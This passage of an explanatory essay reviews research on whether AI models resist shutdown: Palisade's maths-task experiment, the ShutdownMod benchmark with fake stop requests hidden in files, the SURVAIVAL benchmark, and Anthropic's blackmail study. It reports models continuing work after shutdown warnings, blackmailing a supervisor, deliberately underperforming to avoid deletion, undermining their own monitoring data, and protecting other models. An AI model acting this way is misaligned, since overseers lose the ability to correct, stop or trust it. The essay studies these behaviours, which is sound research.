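These choices were only about descriptions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. The models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a job if it was tedious, such as sorting a list, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models had stronger preferences, with fewer cycles among them. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe similar tests for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Wang and colleagues, those tests cover only five features of a task (harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency), which don't include the model's own survival.

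*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found less coherence. The study used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improves. Sixteen model configurations met this standard in an average of 59.5 per cent of cases, and the best did so in 80.1 per cent. The test is demanding, because one small dip counts as a failure, and most choices did move in the right direction. But the models could tell which of two versions was better when they compared them directly, so they had not simply misunderstood the options. The largest of three GPT-5.4 models was less coherent than the middle one, though all three improved when they could reason before answering.

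For shutdown, it matters more whether a model acts on its rankings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted about 94 per cent of their further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language models that didn't know which outcome was on offer judged work done for outcomes the writer ranked high against work done for outcomes it ranked low. They preferred the work done for high-ranked outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the writer to do well, the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time. The models could therefore produce better work, but offering them an outcome they ranked highly did not make them do so.

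*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences fitted to models' answers did not fully predict what they did in games. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found substantial but imperfect consistency in simulated medical decisions. All the models tested in that study were poor at describing the priorities their own decisions implied, which is a reason to be cautious about the explanations models give for resisting shutdown.

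Agents that ask a language model what a person wants face a related problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the estimates. An agent that learned values from such estimates could therefore receive evidence that does not fit any hypothesis in its prior.

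Language models' rankings of outcomes predict their choices between described outcomes fairly well, but there is little evidence that these rankings drive the rest of their behaviour. A model might rank its survival highly and do nothing to secure it. Another might resist a shutdown because it would interrupt its work, even with no interest in survival. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by watching what models do.

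### An unfinished set of maths problems

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. As Thorstad describes it, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

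When the researchers told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they added that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad cautions that this is a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

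Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated the cause with a similar set-up. They used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model went straight ahead with the shutdown. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs for each condition.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
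| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also explained how to comply, and with them o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs. In a one-week replication published on the blog of BlueDot, an AI safety course provider, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with DeepMind's.

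Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. The user had asked the model to do the maths and to comply with shutdown, without making clear which took priority. The model's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The fourth condition is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models, because the threat of permanent replacement made no difference once the priorities were clear.

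Critics replied online that this explanation is an example of instrumental convergence, not an alternative to it. In the formula from the first section, the unfinished maths makes V(on) greater than V(off), and a clear instruction raises the cost c of interfering for a model trained to follow instructions. The last condition fits this reading because the model had already finished its task, like LeCun's robot after it has delivered the coffee. A member of the Palisade team has since written that both sides attribute much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive.

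Researchers still disagree about how dangerous such a drive is. Defenders of the DeepMind interpretation are less worried about a goal that a user types in, because the user can add a rule that stopping comes first. They would worry more about a long-term goal that a model carries from one conversation to the next. A critic answered that survival would help with almost any goal, so a model given a new goal every morning could conclude each time that it should stay on. The experiments are consistent with both points. The added rule worked in them, but it named the behaviour it was meant to prevent, and a user can't list every unwanted means to a goal in advance.

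### Stop requests during real work

Maths puzzles with a surprise shutdown warning are unlike most of the work agents do. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used records of agents working on ordinary tasks, cutting each record off partway through and inserting a request to stop. It drew 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (real software faults), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (records of developers working with coding assistants). Combining each task with seven models, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption gave 63,000 tests. The agent could check whether a request came from its authorised operator. Biyani and colleagues counted it as non-compliant if it postponed the shutdown, refused or carried on working.

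The overall rates were low: 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. They were often much higher in a smaller set of runs where the agent could not check the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake requests in files that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The correct response to these was to keep working. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

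| Model | Non-compliance, with a check | Non-compliance, without a check | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

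When agents had no way to check whether a shutdown request was genuine, some models ignored many genuine requests, while others obeyed many fake ones. Part of what looks like shutdown resistance is therefore doubt about who is asking, since an agent that ignores a message because it might be an attack isn't defending itself against its operator. On Terminal-Bench, where agents could check, they called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the check.

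On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about authority doesn't explain all non-compliance. The most common reason agents gave there was that the task came first (25.8 per cent), and in a further 8 per cent of responses they said that the work was nearly finished. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent early in a session to 1.2 per cent near the end, partly because more agents said that they were nearly finished. This fits the idea of survival as a means to the task, since an agent that is almost done can secure the whole result with little further work. The pattern didn't hold on Terminal-Bench, where the rate peaked in the middle of sessions and then fell.

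The wording of the shutdown request also affected compliance. In the main tests, agents complied most often when they were told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to defer only if a press of the switch is evidence against its action, and a cancellation is clear evidence that finishing the task is worth nothing to the people who asked for it. A warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget, the amount of text it may process, gives no such evidence. This warning caused the most non-compliance on SWE-bench, and some agents treated it as a reason to hurry. Information about the task can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the runs without a check, agents complied most often with an emergency halt from a human overseer, which gave no information about whether the work was still useful.

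Biyani and colleagues used other language models to judge whether each transcript came from a test. These models rated the SWE-chat tests about as test-like as transcripts of genuine use, so the low rates there probably aren't due only to models recognising that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge two important gaps: the experiment doesn't measure whether an agent would try to prevent anyone from issuing the request, and it covers only goals given in the prompt, not any that a model may have acquired in training.

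### When the agent learns what will happen to it

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that know how a decision will affect them. In a typical scenario, a hospital's pharmacy agent finds a fault in its own dose checks, and reporting it will lead to the agent's removal. A simulated person leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more. The benchmark's 142 scenarios include decisions about whether to accept shutdown, hand work to a replacement, accept retraining or give up computing resources.

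Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes across 15 models, and in 70 per cent of those episodes the outcome the person wanted didn't happen. Self-preservation rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply in at most 1.1 per cent of Biyani and colleagues' main tests. Among other differences between the experiments, Zhang and colleagues count an agent as self-preserving even if it protests and then complies, and they designed most of their scenarios to put the agent under strong pressure. A rate from either experiment therefore describes how a model behaves in a certain kind of situation, not a fixed tendency to preserve itself.

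The benchmark's broad definition of self-preservation may also cover some of the deference that is an unsure agent's best move in the off-switch game. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a self-preservation rate of 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of those episodes it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, though they acknowledge that deferring can be reasonable.

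When agents showed self-preservation, they cited their own fate in 37 per cent of cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. To find out what influenced these reasons, Zhang and colleagues changed one feature at a time in 12 of the scenarios. The table shows the percentage of all episodes in which an agent both showed self-preservation and cited a given reason.

| Change to the scenario | Own fate | The task |
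|---|---|---|
| None: the agent faces permanent deletion | 10 | 12 |
| The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | 3 | 12 |
| The work is less likely to fail without the agent | about 10 | about 6 |
| The agent has less freedom in how it works | about 10 | about 6 |
| The person is less willing to accept harm to others | about 10 | about 6 |

Sparing agents from deletion affected one kind of reason but not the other, which is the best evidence so far that the behaviour has more than one cause. We would not expect this difference if every agent acted to preserve itself only to finish its task. The third row fits the theory of agents whose utility depends on results, which gain less by staying on if others can manage without them.

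The reasons agents give can be wrong, as Yamin and colleagues' medical study suggests. In this benchmark, agents' words matched their actions in only 43 per cent of self-preservation episodes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would bear the consequences. An agent preparing data for a monitoring system undermined the work in 21 per cent of episodes when the system would monitor the agent itself, but in 7 per cent when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. An agent taking a test deliberately did badly in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to its deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not. These differences are evidence that some agents act to protect themselves, whatever reason they give.

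Other paired comparisons suggest that agents resist out of concern for people. A coding agent resisted deleting itself and its memory in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a budget cut threatened an ordinary software tool and not the agent, agents resisted in 64 per cent of episodes, compared with 51 per cent when the cut threatened the agent itself.

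### Blackmail, other models and human text

In an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, a model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so in 55.1 per cent of the samples in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said the situation was a test. Adding rules against such behaviour to the prompt reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

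One version is especially informative because it removed the usual motive for resisting replacement, which is to protect one's goals. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would have exactly the same goals as they did. An agent that cared only about results should have had no reason to resist, since its successor would pursue them at least as well. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some doubted the description of the replacement, which would restore the usual motive. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical or reasoned badly about the company's interests. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

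Models also acted to keep other models running in a University of California study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggested that the models might be copying behaviour found in human data, since people protect loved ones and even strangers, or that they might have a general aversion to harming other agents. A second study, by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford, reportedly found that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases. That figure comes from AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news item based on a report in the German newspaper Bild.

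The classical argument doesn't predict that an agent will protect another model from shutdown unless the agent needs that model for its task or, like Bostrom's duplicated programs, shares a goal with it. The agent itself will keep running whether or not it protects an unrelated model. Imitation of human text and concern for others both explain the behaviour better, but they are hard to tell apart because a model could have learned concern for others from the same text.

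If agents are imitating stories, their behaviour should depend on how a scenario is told, whereas an agent with a utility function over outcomes should respond only to what it expects to happen. Zhang and colleagues varied how plainly or dramatically a scenario described the consequences for the agent, and this significantly affected how often agents blocked the outcome, which is some evidence for imitation. But the wording may also have affected whether the agents believed the consequences were real, and that would matter to an agent with stable utilities too.

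### Experiments on uncertainty about the goal

None of these studies directly varies how uncertain an agent is about its goal. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark comes closest, by varying how likely the work is to fail without the agent. They adapted this feature from the off-switch game, reasoning that an agent that expects failure without it will be more confident that people are better off if it stays on. But this changes what the agent expects to happen after its shutdown, and leaves its task as clear as before.

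In the maths experiments, models resisted shutdown more when the instructions were less clear about which of two demands took priority. Asking for the next problem triggered the shutdown automatically, so the shutdown gave the model no evidence about whether anyone wanted its work. This result therefore need not contradict the one from the off-switch game, though the two may look like opposites.

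A direct test would give agents the same task and the same means of staying on, but vary how much they knew about what the user wanted. In half the runs, a person would respond to the agent's proposal by telling it to stop, and in the other half, a timer would stop it whatever it proposed. If language-model agents reason like the robot in the off-switch game, greater uncertainty about what the user wants should make them more willing to stop for the person, but no more willing to stop for the timer.
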